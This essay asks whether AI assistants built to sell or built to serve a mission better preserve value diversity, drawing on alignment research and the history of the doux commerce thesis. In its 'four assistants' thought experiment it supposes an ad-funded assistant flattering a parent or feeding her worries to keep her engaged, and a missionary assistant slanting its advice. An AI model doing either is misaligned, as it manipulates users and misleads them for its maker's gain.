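# Does AI built to sell protect a diversity of values better than AI built to serve a mission?

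## What is being compared, and what would count as preserving pluralism?

AI assistants now answer questions on almost any subject, including grief, marriage and what to teach a child, and their answers carry values. The need to earn money from customers or advertisers does much to shape those values, and so do the developer's own religious, political or ethical ideals. In the eighteenth century, several European writers argued that commerce makes people milder and less fanatical, since a merchant who wants to trade with everyone has little reason to convert them. This argument, known as *doux commerce* (French for "gentle commerce"), was directed against zealotry, which combines certainty about one's own ideals with a readiness to impose them on others. If the argument holds for AI, an assistant built to sell will leave people freer to keep their different outlooks than one built to serve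 a cause.

### How a language model gets its values

The assistants run on large language models, programs that a developer first trains to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The model picks up values from that writing. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that if many people online answer a question one way and a few answer it another way, this training pushes the model to reproduce both answers in roughly those proportions. The model at this stage therefore reflects the views of many people more than those of any one person, but it doesn't represent everyone equally. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a tilt towards English-speaking, richer and more advantaged populations.

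The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate sample replies. To measure its effect, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to small open models at intervals during training, and had another model sort the answers into support, neutral and oppose. Fine-tuning set most of the models' values, and did so quickly. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the run. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, gained almost no neutrality and moved 15 points towards support, even though Alpaca was meant to teach instruction-following.

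Developers then usually add preference training, in which people or another AI compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that the standard preference datasets barely changed their models' values, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same ones. When the researchers built pairs that differed sharply in values, the training did shift the models. These models had three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the exact balance between the training stages may differ in larger models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that if some groups are over-represented among the judges, the model will pick up that skew. Sorensen and colleagues add that the usual method fits the average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

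Some developers also publish a value document, a statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. The two companies use them somewhat differently. Anthropic uses its constitution in training to generate artificial training data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do, and written mainly for human readers. Both companies concede that their models do not always follow these documents.

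The last layer is instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, and the user adds requests. OpenAI ranks these in a "chain of command", with a few hard rules that neither businesses nor users can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Much of the room for different values is in those defaults, which a user can change if she knows she can and thinks to ask.

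### Two pressures, often on the same developer

Commercially motivated AI is AI whose behaviour depends mainly on what customers, or advertisers who want to reach them, will pay for. Mission-aligned AI is AI that a group, such as a company, movement, faith, party or state, trains to act on that group's ideals. These definitions describe pressures on developers, and it is hard to find a developer that faces only one.

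Anthropic clearly has both commercial and mission aims. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect most of the board. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as embodying the company's mission and as "central to Anthropic's commercial success", which pays for the mission. OpenAI, also a public benefit corporation, says it intends to train its models for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and it lists keeping its "license to operate" among its goals.

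Observers disagree about which pressure wins. Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* calls the two companies "at most mission-constrained profit-maximizers", and a reader replied that their need for investors' money pushes them further towards profit than the label suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a company claiming a great mission while trying to sound like a normal business. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the real test comes when the public benefit starts to cost money. That seems right, because the charter specifies which interests the directors must consider but lets them decide how much weight to give each one. Nobody can therefore classify a developer as purely commercial or purely mission-driven by reading its legal papers.

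Religious developers also combine mission and commerce, but they start with the mission and need subscribers to sustain it. The company Longbeard makes Magisterium AI, an assistant that draws on more than 28,000 Catholic texts, and promises "full alignment with Church teaching". *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025) quotes Longbeard's founder as saying he wants to make that teaching available to anyone in the world. The app gives 90 free queries a week and charges for more.

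LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the question "is it aligned?" is incomplete without "for whom, and at what cost?" Commercial pressure favours whoever pays, and a mission favours what the group behind it values. Neither automatically takes into account people who are affected by the AI's answers but belong to neither group, such as the child whose upbringing a parent asks about.

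The comparison also has to separate why an assistant was built from the values it was given. A group's ideal can be that people should live by their own convictions, and an assistant trained on that ideal serves a tolerant mission. OpenAI gives a reason of this kind for not training its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, saying the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same restraint also suits a firm that wants customers everywhere. An assistant with a narrow set of values isn't necessarily imposing them, either. Magisterium AI answers from one tradition, but its users chose to install it.

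A profit motive does not guarantee neutral content. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 widely used models respond when told that a lifelong member of one religious group feels drawn to another and asked for their thoughts. It covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and scored each reply from strong discouragement to strong encouragement. No model actively advocated a conversion, but every model consistently favoured some groups over others. On average, the replies encouraged people to join Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism more than to leave them, while atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses fared worst. Nobody would have predicted this pattern from a mission statement, but the researchers decline to call it bias because faiths differ in how open they are to converts.

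Some religious critics go further and regard broad acceptability as a worldview itself. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, had AI judges score 20 models against a general standard of human flourishing and then against a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points out of 100 lower on the Christian standard, and 31 points lower on faith and spirituality. The critics blame "Procedural Secularism", a habit of avoiding theology and appealing to autonomy and well-being. Their employer, Gloo, sells AI tools to religious organisations and wants to influence how developers train AI, as Axios reported in *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). Much of the drop also follows from the study's design, since the Christian standard rewards biblical grounding that the questions did not request.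 Still, an answer that puts personal autonomy first takes a position, even if few customers complain about it.

### Pluralism in a model

Suppose a religious parent asks an assistant how to raise a child in the faith. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could be pluralistic when it replies.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply to a question covers every reasonable answer, meaning every answer with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or substantial public support. The parent would read about daily prayer at home, religious schooling, attending services while talking openly about doubt, and waiting until the child is old enough to choose. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly gives weak positions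 a false equality with strong ones.

*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can take on an outlook on request. Given a question and an attribute, such as "Orthodox Jewish", it gives an answer that follows from that attribute. The parent names her tradition and gets advice from within it. The developer must decide which outlooks to allow, and a crude attribute produces stereotyped answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further risk of personal echo chambers, in which the assistant only reinforces what the user already believes.

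A model has *distributional pluralism*, relative to some population, if it gives each answer as often as that population would. If 30 per cent of a country's parents would recommend a religious school, 30 per cent of the model's replies would too. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it is a strange way to advise one parent, who gets a single randomly drawn reply. Someone also has to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a product with users in every country.

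A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, put 150 everyday ethical questions, some about family and parenting, to 27 models without saying anything about the user. About 8 per cent of the answers mentioned religion, even counting suggestions to meditate. That figure understates how often models mention religion in general, because the researchers had kept the 150 questions, out of 343, on which the models fell furthest short of what survey respondents expected. On average, those respondents had said only that religion might "maybe" come up. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) found that models also seldom mentioned religion in financial advice unless the prompt included a user's or adviser's faith, in which case they often quoted scripture or added moral language. So a parent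 who asks about a child's nightmares will probably hear nothing about prayer unless she mentions her faith, and then she may get more scripture than she wanted.

### Pluralism in a society

All three definitions describe a single model, but the larger concern is value diversity, the range of moral, religious and political outlooks that people in a society hold and can live by. An AI system is pluralism-preserving if it leaves that range no smaller than it would have been without the system, for minorities as well as for the majority. Outlooks died out before AI assistants existed, and a system is not to blame for losses that would have happened anyway.

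*Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a legal study, argues that democratic debate depends on "genuinely diverse frameworks for understanding a problem". It draws on a European human-rights judgment in a case against Italy, which held that formal access to the airwaves is not enough if the programmes do not reflect the variety of opinion in society. By analogy, a model that can produce any outlook on request does little for diversity if nearly everyone uses the default.

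Even a perfectly even-handed model could reduce the range of ways of life in a society. Imagine a country of ten equal communities, each with its own outlook. In each community, 90 per cent of members share the local outlook, and the rest are divided evenly among the other nine. Everyone uses the same assistant, which presents all ten outlooks fairly. Each year a tenth of the people, moved by what they read, choose again at random from the ten. The share of each community holding its original outlook falls from 90 per cent to about 38 per cent after ten years and about 20 per cent after twenty. A national survey would show no change, because a tenth of the population still holds each outlook. But some ways of life need a community where most neighbours keep the same holy days, and no such community is left.

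Real people do not choose their convictions at random, and the calculation shows only that the effect is possible. Some evidence points the same way. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral model shifted opinion more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, because the neutral view differs from what a like-minded group already believes. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on people. Outside religion, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites earlier work in which help from ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

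Conversely, ten narrow assistants, each faithfully representing one tradition, would all fail the Overton definition but together might sustain all ten traditions. Whether that makes a society pluralist depends on whether people can move between those traditions.

### One parent, four assistants

Suppose four different assistants answer the parent. The first is sold by subscription to everybody. Its maker loses a customer whenever an offended parent of any faith cancels, so the maker has reason to build an assistant that gives carefully worded help with whichever faith she names and avoids religion when she names none. The second is free and funded by advertising, so its maker earns more the longer she uses it. That assistant might flatter her or feed her worries about the local school if that brings her back.

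The other two serve missions. A foundation runs the third assistant in the belief that people should work out their own convictions. The assistant helps her, but it may also ask what the child thinks, whether or not she wanted to discuss that, because even a mission of tolerance promotes particular values. A movement that seeks converts runs the fourth. It may give her the most detailed and confident advice, and the best of the four, if she belongs to the movement, but its advice will lean towards the movement's faith if she belongs to another.

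The four replies could look similar on a single evening. The differences would show across many parents and over years, and three tests can detect them.

- **Service:** can minorities get help on their own terms? A parent from a small faith should receive an answer that her fellow believers would recognise as theirs.
- **Distinctness:** do outlooks stay distinct over time? This is the test that the imaginary country fails, however fair its assistant.
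- **Exit:** can people leave or change course? The parent should be able to switch assistants, the child to grow up and reject the faith or return to it, and the society to undo a choice of values that it regrets. The opposite is lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes permanent, or nearly so.

Ten sealed communities, each with an assistant that never mentions the outside world, would pass the tests of service and distinctness but fail the test of exit. The tests can also conflict, because people who are free to leave a small faith sometimes do. The distinctness test has to allow for such departures, because losing members who heard other views and preferred them is a different kind of loss from losing members because every assistant answered their questions in somebody else's terms.

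## Why did eighteenth-century writers think commerce tames zealotry?

The case for commerce grew out of religious wars. Catholics and Protestants fought each other in France from 1562 to 1598 and across central Europe from 1618 to 1648, and religion helped to drive England into civil war in the 1640s. Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685. Preachers on every side had urged people to be virtuous, but this had not helped, since a man who killed heretics usually thought he was doing his duty. Writers who wanted peace began to look for a restraint that did not depend on making people more virtuous.

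### How avarice became an interest

The economist Albert Hirschman traced this search in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the book that made *doux commerce* a familiar idea among modern scholars. He began with avarice, which Augustine had condemned along with the lust for power and sexual lust, and which medieval Christians counted among the deadly sins. By the seventeenth century many writers had stopped expecting sermons to restrain such passions. Some wanted the state to do it by force, but rulers have passions too. Others, including Francis Bacon and Spinoza, thought that one passion might check another, but it was still unclear which passion was steady enough to do this.

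One answer came from a change in the meaning of "interest". Writers on statecraft first used the word for whatever a prince stands to gain when he thinks clearly about his position; the Duke of Rohan wrote in 1638 that princes command peoples and interest commands princes. Over the following century it came to mean mainly economic advantage, which gave the love of money a more respectable name. People now thought this love combined the energy of a passion with some of the foresight of reason. It also made people predictable. A man who wants a profit will probably do tomorrow what he did today, so his neighbours can plan around him, whereas a man who wants glory may do almost anything. Moralists had always complained that the miser never has enough, but now even that counted in his favour, because a desire that is never satisfied does not weaken. David Hume called the desire for gain a universal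 passion, at work in all times, places and persons.

Eighteenth-century writers could hold this view without admiring merchants. Hirschman's later essay *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) describes thinkers who took "man as he really is", largely unmoved by religious and moral instruction, and who relied on interest where earlier writers had relied on love and charity. They did not expect a commercial society to produce remarkable people. Hirschman wrote in his 1977 book, in a line quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, that capitalism was "supposed to repress certain human drives" and to make people more "one-dimensional". He was answering later critics who treated this effect as an accidental result of the profit motive. This is an awkward starting point for a defense of value diversity, since people whose passions have cooled will fight less about religion but may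 also differ less.

### Four ways commerce might restrain people

Montesquieu, a French judge and political philosopher, gave the thesis its best-known statement in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Its twentieth book, published in English as *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), opens with the claim that commerce "cures destructive prejudices". He added that gentle manners and commerce go together almost as a general rule. His first explanation was that trade had spread knowledge of other nations' customs, so people could compare them with their own.

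That explanation depends on traders learning something about one another. Most versions of the thesis require less of traders but are vaguer, and Hirschman found the period's literature "not very communicative" about how commerce was supposed to have this effect. Together, though, the texts contain four separate mechanisms, and one can fail in cases where another works.

One argument was that interest displaces passion. A person who trades thinks regularly about his gains and begins to judge actions by what they cost him. A quarrel over doctrine takes time and earns him nothing, so he drops it, and after enough years he may no longer feel the anger that started it. Samuel Ricard, whose handbook for merchants first appeared in 1704 and was still being reissued in the 1780s, wrote that through commerce interest supersedes "the moral and physical passions". Voltaire, the French writer who spent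 almost three years in England in the 1720s, made the same point as a joke in the seventh of his letters on England. If Oliver Cromwell, who had led a Puritan army and beheaded a king, came back to life, he would be "a wealthy City trader, and no more". The argument's weak point is its assumption that passion and interest conflict, since a crusader who expects plunder is driven by both.

Mutual need works differently, because it restrains people without making them less angry. A buyer and a seller each lose something if the other is ruined or driven away, so each has a reason to tolerate the other. Montesquieu argued that nations that trade come to depend on each other, which inclines them to peace. Thomas Paine, in *Rights of Man* (1792), extended the argument to individuals, calling commerce "a pacific system, operating to cordialise mankind" by making both nations and individuals useful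 to each other. Montesquieu, more cautiously, thought that the spirit of commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way, and that where people live by that spirit alone, they do even the smallest acts of humanity only for money. Mutual need also protects only people who have something to offer and are free to withhold it, so it did not protect enslaved Africans, whom European merchants bought and sold as goods.

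Ricard's most detailed passage concerns reputation. A merchant depends on credit, and his lenders know him mainly by his conduct. He therefore becomes "supple, bending and serviceable" where he used to be proud, learns to deliberate before he speaks, and avoids any scandal that might damage his standing. Ricard allowed that the change might be only outward, writing that the merchant flees vice, "or at least his demeanour exhibits decency", and Hirschman commented that society may have to accept a bit of hypocrisy. The hypocrisy hardly matters to a religious minority, at least at first, because a Jewish supplier can do business with a Christian who privately despises him but takes care never to show it.

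But a merchant earns a good reputation by doing whatever his customers approve of. Suppose a third of a draper's customers belong to a minority church and the rest to his own. He has good reason to be polite to the minority, because he may lose a third of his sales if he insults them. If the majority decides to boycott any shop that serves heretics, he may lose two thirds of his sales by serving them, and the same concern for his reputation now leads him to turn them away. Ricard's merchant is restrained because he wants the good opinion of "present and future acquaintances", and this restrains him most when he cannot tell who they will be or what they will believe.

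The fourth mechanism applies to rulers. A king can seize land, but a merchant can hold his wealth in paper and move it abroad. Montesquieu wrote that the Jews of medieval Europe, whom kings had repeatedly robbed and expelled, invented the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place. After that, their property could leave without a trace. (Historians now regard this story as a legend, though bills of exchange did make wealth easier to move.) A ruler who persecuted merchants would drive their money out and end up poorer, so rulers had to learn moderation. Montesquieu thought people were fortunate to be in a situation where their passions prompt them to be wicked but it is in their interest not to be, a sentence Hirschman put at the front of his book.

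Sir James Steuart, a Scottish economist, reached a similar conclusion in 1767 for a different reason. He thought modern economies had become so complicated that a ruler would hold back because he couldn't interfere in one place without causing trouble for himself in others. He compared the modern economy to a watch so delicate that any but the gentlest touch will break it, and called it the most effective bridle ever invented against the folly of despotism. Like Montesquieu's argument that rulers hold back because their victims can leave, Steuart's doesn't require the ruler to believe in toleration.

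Commerce restrains a ruler only if he cares about being rich, however, and Louis XIV went on persecuting Protestants even as many of their merchants and craftsmen left for England and the Netherlands. Montesquieu saw the difficulty himself. He reported that the Russian empress had expelled the Jews in 1745 for sending abroad the money of people exiled to Siberia. Commerce needs money to move freely between countries, but Russia's laws forbade this, so Russia went without the commerce. Céline Spector, in a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, concludes that "commerce cannot impose freedom". Prosperity may even help a despot. According to an essay in Public Books' *B-Sides*, Hirschman ended his book with nineteenth-century observers who feared that people who love comfort and calm will accept a despot as long as business is good.

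Of the four mechanisms, only the displacement of passion changes what people want. The others change their incentives, so a merchant restrained by them might go back to persecuting his neighbours once the trade ended.

### What Voltaire described at the Royal Exchange

Writers on this subject most often quote a scene from Voltaire's *Letters concerning the English Nation* (1733). At the Royal Exchange, where London's merchants did business, Jews, Muslims and Christians deal with one another as if they shared a religion, and call only bankrupts infidels. Presbyterians trust Anabaptists there, and Anglicans accept the word of Quakers.

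The merchants then leave, some for the synagogue and others for a drink. One man has himself baptised in a great tub. Another has his son circumcised, to the sound of Hebrew words he does not understand. Some Quakers go to their meeting to wait for inspiration with their hats on, "et tous sont contents" (and all are content). Some English editions leave out these sentences, but they are in the French text, *Sur les presbytériens*.

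Voltaire plainly finds the rites absurd, but in his account nobody at the Exchange has changed his religion or come to think better of anyone else's. Just before the scene, he remarks that most of the sects' preachers detest one another. For a few hours a day the merchants don't need to settle whether infants should be baptised, so they leave the matter alone, and afterwards each man goes back to a congregation that has settled it. The different faiths survive because commerce suspends the quarrel without resolving it. This depends on business occupying only part of life and on the merchants having somewhere else to go when it is over.

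It is less clear that the Exchange caused the peace. Voltaire describes the two together without saying that one caused the other, though the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, reads the letter as attributing London's religious calm to the market. Elsewhere in his letters he offers other reasons for the calm. He writes that religious rage ended with the civil wars. The Whig government no longer allowed the Anglican clergy to hold their national assembly, where they had once condemned impious books to be burned. William III and his Parliament had granted the dissenting sects toleration by law. Any of these could have produced a calm in which merchants of different faiths could meet, so the mixed crowd at the Exchange may have been a result of toleration at least as much as a source of it.

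The toleration was also incomplete. As the Independent Institute itself points out, England still had laws against nonconformists (Protestants outside the Church of England) and atheists. Voltaire reports in his fifth letter that nobody could hold public office in England or Ireland without belonging to the established Church, and in his seventh that Christians who denied the Trinity were too few to be allowed public worship. The City of London allowed only twelve Jewish brokers on the Exchange. The Voltaire Foundation's *Religion in eighteenth-century England* remarks that he painted English harmony "more rosily than it was". He had a motive, because he was writing partly with France in mind, where the authorities burned the book.

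The Quakers show how trade and unequal laws could together weaken a sect. Voltaire says they had to live by trade because every public post required an oath, which they refused on principle to swear. Their refusal did them no harm on the Exchange, where merchants took a Quaker's word. Many grew rich, but their children, he says, wanted honours, buttons and ruffles, were ashamed to be called Quakers, and joined the Church of England "merely to be in the fashion". He thought the sect was shrinking daily, and he expected the established religion to absorb all the others wherever conscience is free. He estimated that less than a twentieth of the nation remained outside the Church.

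That is one witty observer's impression, and he was wrong about the Quakers, who still exist. But it bears directly on the test of distinctness. Commerce gave a small sect a living and its neighbours' trust, much more than the law gave it. It also gave the sect's children the means to enter a society that reserved its rewards for members of another church, and they left the sect without being persecuted into it.

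### How widely people believed it

Hirschman wrote in 1982 that by the middle of the eighteenth century the civilising power of commerce was "the conventional wisdom", and that Jean-Jacques Rousseau rebelled against it. Historians have since objected that he made opinion look far more united than it was. Terjanian (2013), in *Commerce and Its Discontents*, grants that the ideas he described appear in works of the period. However, the phrase *doux commerce* ("gentle commerce") is hard to find in French writing on political economy. Montaigne used it in 1588 for the company of women, and later authors used it for the exchange of ideas. Karl Marx used it sarcastically in 1867, about Dutch colonists who kidnapped people in Celebes to work as slaves in Java.

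Terjanian also shows that the same writers often expressed both praise and disgust for commerce. Just before the Seven Years War began in 1756, the poet Firmin Douin de Caen published an ode to commerce that earned him a certificate of merit from the French Academy. Halfway through the poem, he calls the slave trade an odious commerce. The *Histoire des deux Indes*, a history of European trade and colonies that Denis Diderot helped to write, went through at least 48 editions between 1770 and 1795 and far outsold Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. It focused more on the failings of the European empires than on their benefits. Its many readers are unlikely to have thought of trade as simply gentle.

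Even Montesquieu was less enthusiastic about commerce than quotations suggest. In his famous sentence, he calls manners gentle and says only that commerce tends to accompany them. A few lines later he writes that commerce "corrupts pure mores", which was Plato's complaint, and that it polishes and softens barbarous ones. Terjanian accuses Hirschman of leaving out the first half. In his 1982 essay, Hirschman quotes Montesquieu as writing "Commerce ... polishes and softens", with the ellipsis marking the omission.

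Most of this criticism does little to weaken the four mechanisms described above, because a mechanism can work whether or not people at the time agreed about it. The missing half-sentence is a stronger objection, because it makes the effect of commerce depend on what a community was like before. Trade may improve a people who have been burning one another's churches. But a community with strict morals and no wish to impose them on anyone has no zealotry to tame, and on Montesquieu's view it could lose some of its strictness. Voltaire's Quakers, who would not fight, swear oaths or take off their hats, were such a community.

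## What do critics say commerce does to values?

Montesquieu mentioned only briefly that commerce can corrupt strict morals, but in the nineteenth century that complaint became far more common than his praise of commerce. Hirschman attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution. European trade had already caused havoc in Africa, Asia and the Americas, but now industry displaced labourers and ruined old skills in Europe itself, and few Europeans still called commerce gentle. In the concluding chapter, *Commerce and Its Discontents (bis)*, Terjanian objects that the criticism was older, citing Rousseau's argument in his 1755 discourse on inequality that civilisation makes men slaves to money. The objection is only partly fair, because Hirschman himself found the complaint among opponents of England's Whig government in the 1730s.

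He was more surprised that the two sides had never argued with each other. For generations, some writers held that commerce makes people honest and others that it destroys honesty, and neither group mentioned the other's case. In his 1982 essay, he compares the rival theories and asks whether more than one can be true.

### Civilising, destructive or feeble?

On the civilising view, a market society produces the habits it needs. Honest and reliable dealers make trade easier, and more trade makes more people honest and reliable. According to the self-destruction thesis, markets do need honesty and trust, but these come from older sources, such as religion and the family. Markets, in this view, weaken those sources by encouraging people to pursue their own interests, and so eventually damage themselves.

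Other critics thought commerce was too weak. In what Hirschman calls the feudal-shackles thesis, merchants and manufacturers were supposed to replace the old order of nobles and soldiers, but they deferred to it instead. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued along these lines during the First World War. He thought a calculating businessman has no use for war, so the fighting had to come from an older warrior mentality that capitalism had failed to change. Hirschman saw that this argument shares an assumption with the eighteenth-century one, that commerce would have civilised Europe if it had been stronger. The argument also can't be tested unless its defenders say in advance how much commerce would be enough, because otherwise they can blame any persecution in a trading country on too little of it.

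The American political scientist Louis Hartz reversed the feudal-shackles thesis in 1955. The United States never had a feudal order to overthrow, and Hartz thought it was worse off for that. Europe had real conservatives and socialists who disagreed about fundamentals, while nearly all Americans shared one liberal creed, which he feared would lead them towards a tyranny of the majority. If Hartz was right, much of the diversity in a commercial society comes from institutions that commerce has not yet removed. But he was writing about political ideas, and his argument fits American religion badly, because the country produced a great many sects.

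Hirschman doubted that the destructive and feeble theses could both hold for one country at one time, because capitalism would have to destroy everything good in the old order while giving in to everything bad. He thought the civilising and destructive theses could be combined more easily. Just as a firm has income and expenses at the same time, trade can build trust between people while teaching them to calculate in parts of life where they never used to. On this view, a market society constantly uses up and renews its moral basis, and what matters is the balance between the two. This is sensible, but it can't be used to predict anything until somebody specifies what tips the balance, and Hirschman accepted that limitation. According to *Après et avec Hirschman* (Skornicki and Debray, 2019), he thought the idea of gentle commerce brilliant but partly mistaken, because it hid the market's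 other effects.

### How commerce might wear convictions away

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels argued that capitalism replaces inherited ties with wages. Under the old order, a labourer belonged to a lord, and custom and religion set what each owed the other. Once the lord can hire anyone and the labourer can work for anyone, a wage replaces the duty, and neither needs the beliefs that used to justify it. Capitalism, they wrote, has drowned religious fervour in "the icy water of egotistical calculation". Ricard and Voltaire had admired this same mechanism, in which interest displaces passion. Marx and Engels did not want the old ties back, since they thought these had hidden exploitation, but they saw that the process would weaken family feeling and patriotism as well as fanaticism.

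The philosopher Max Horkheimer argued, in wartime lectures published in 1947 and discussed by Hirschman, that people in a society organised around self-interest use reason to choose means and no longer expect it to tell them which ends are worth having. A person may keep her faith, but only as something she happens to want, so she has little reason to impose it on her neighbours or insist on it with her children.

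Prices can also change what a good means to people. The economist Fred Hirsch called this the "commercialisation effect" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Rodrigues and Carvalho (2005) explain in *The Continuing Relevance of Fred Hirsch's Insights on Markets and Morality* that an activity people once performed out of love or obligation becomes a different activity when they supply it for money. The philosopher Michael Sandel made the idea widely known in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), where he argued that putting a price on some goods corrupts them. In a standard example, nurseries in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late. Menzies and Hay recount in *Economics and the Virtues* that parents took the fine as the price of extra childcare, so lateness increased, and it didn't fall when the fine ended.

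If the members of a congregation take turns sitting with the dying and then decide to pay a nurse to do it, the dying may be better cared for, but the members no longer do the work that taught them what their faith requires. Payment doesn't always have this effect. Churches have paid their clergy for centuries, and few worshippers think of a sermon as something they have bought.

Hirsch's larger claim was that markets depend on inherited morals. Buyers and sellers rely on truthfulness, restraint and a sense of obligation. He thought these rested in considerable part on religious belief, and that the market's individualism weakens that belief. Economists had overlooked the problem, he wrote, because they treated this minimum of morality as "a kind of permanent free good" (quoted in The Daly News, 2014). Hirschman's complaint about the eighteenth-century writers also applies to Hirsch, who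 describes the result more clearly than he explains how the market produces it.

Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), proposed a more definite mechanism. Capitalism trains people to ask what every custom is good for. They first question the authority of kings and popes, who have no satisfactory answer, and then question private property. By then, ownership has also shifted from factories to shares, and nobody would die defending shares as a man might once have died defending his own factory. Schumpeter predicted that socialism would replace capitalism as a result. Kingston (2024), in *Schumpeter's vision*, judges that he was right about the decay and wrong about socialism, although the prediction about socialism is much easier to check.

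Schumpeter made a more troubling point for anyone who hopes commerce will tame zealotry. He thought capitalism removes the sacred traditions that used to restrain people's irrational impulses but leaves those impulses as strong as before. If so, a society could lose its old faiths and then gain new fanatics whom no church elders could calm.

Tocqueville worried in the second volume of *Democracy In America* (1840) that commerce could weaken self-government. He argued that people intent on making a fortune come to see voting and public meetings as interruptions. Nobody has to take their rights by force, because "they themselves willingly loosen their hold". An ambitious man or a small faction can then rule them, as long as there is order and business is good. Zealots might therefore govern a trading nation even if it has very few of them, because most people are occupied with business.

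Tocqueville thought this was avoidable. He said every trading people he could name, from the Tyrians to the English, had also been free. He thought the Americans had escaped the danger so far because they saw freedom as the best protection for their prosperity, and because religion turned their minds to other things once a week. But Hirsch thought the market was weakening religion.

### Can a market society renew what it uses up?

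The economist Bowles (2011) modelled the self-destruction thesis in *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?* In his model, markets crowd out virtue because they reward self-interest and make it seem acceptable in more situations. Where virtue is scarce, people rely more on markets, because a market works tolerably among selfish people while a partnership or a gift does not. Each change reinforces the other, so a society could move towards more markets and less virtue without anyone choosing that outcome.

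Bowles granted that incentives sometimes displace ethical motives. But when he compared experiments across countries, he found that people in liberal market societies were on the whole more willing than people elsewhere to pay for a common good and to accept criticism for not paying. He proposed that the rule of law explains this difference more than the market itself does.

Two strangers meet to trade. If both are honest, each gains 4. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 2. If the other trader is honest with probability *p*, an honest trader gains 4*p* on average and a cheat gains 2 + *p*, so honesty is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. If courts recover part of the victim's loss, leaving the victim with 1 and the cheat with 2, an honest trader gains 1 + 3*p* on average and a cheat gains 2, so honesty is the better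 choice whenever *p* is above one third. A trader who thinks a stranger is as likely to be honest as not will therefore cheat if the courts don't recover losses, but deal fairly if they do.

This is a good answer to Hirsch because it identifies a source of trust that doesn't depend on inherited religion. It also fits Bowles's comparison of Sweden with the United States, which relies more on markets and where people trust strangers less. But it doesn't show that trade itself makes anyone virtuous. Menzies and Hay raise the same difficulty about the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who argues that markets teach virtue. They suggest that people may learn their virtues elsewhere and bring them to market.

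Bowles's account is the best defense of commercial society against the charge that it erodes its own morals, but it also describes commercial society as eroding differences in values. People used to need their clan or congregation partly as insurance, because only a cousin or a fellow believer would vouch for them or help them after a disaster. Courts and social insurance make those ties less valuable, and Bowles thinks liberal society gains from their decline. He also cites the anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who argued that a national market could work only after more universal values had replaced many local cultures. National schools, in which strangers teach other people's children, helped make that change.

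### Tolerance without difference

Marx and Engels describe both effects in a single paragraph. Cheap goods force even the most stubborn "hatred of foreigners to capitulate", and a few lines later the class that sells the goods "creates a world after its own image". Together, these lines support the objection that matters most for pluralism, which is that commerce can make people more tolerant of those who differ from them while also reducing how much people differ. Persecution can end because people have learned to live beside a faith they think false, but it can also end because hardly anyone still holds a faith strongly enough to find another one offensive.

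Commerce could make zealots less certain of their beliefs or less ready to impose them on others. If they only become less ready to impose them, the merchants of Voltaire's Exchange still go back to their separate congregations. If they lose the certainty itself, their neighbours are just as safe, but the congregations may be gone after a generation or two. Some certainties are no loss, above all the certainty that heretics ought to burn, but critics doubt that commerce can weaken those without weakening the rest.

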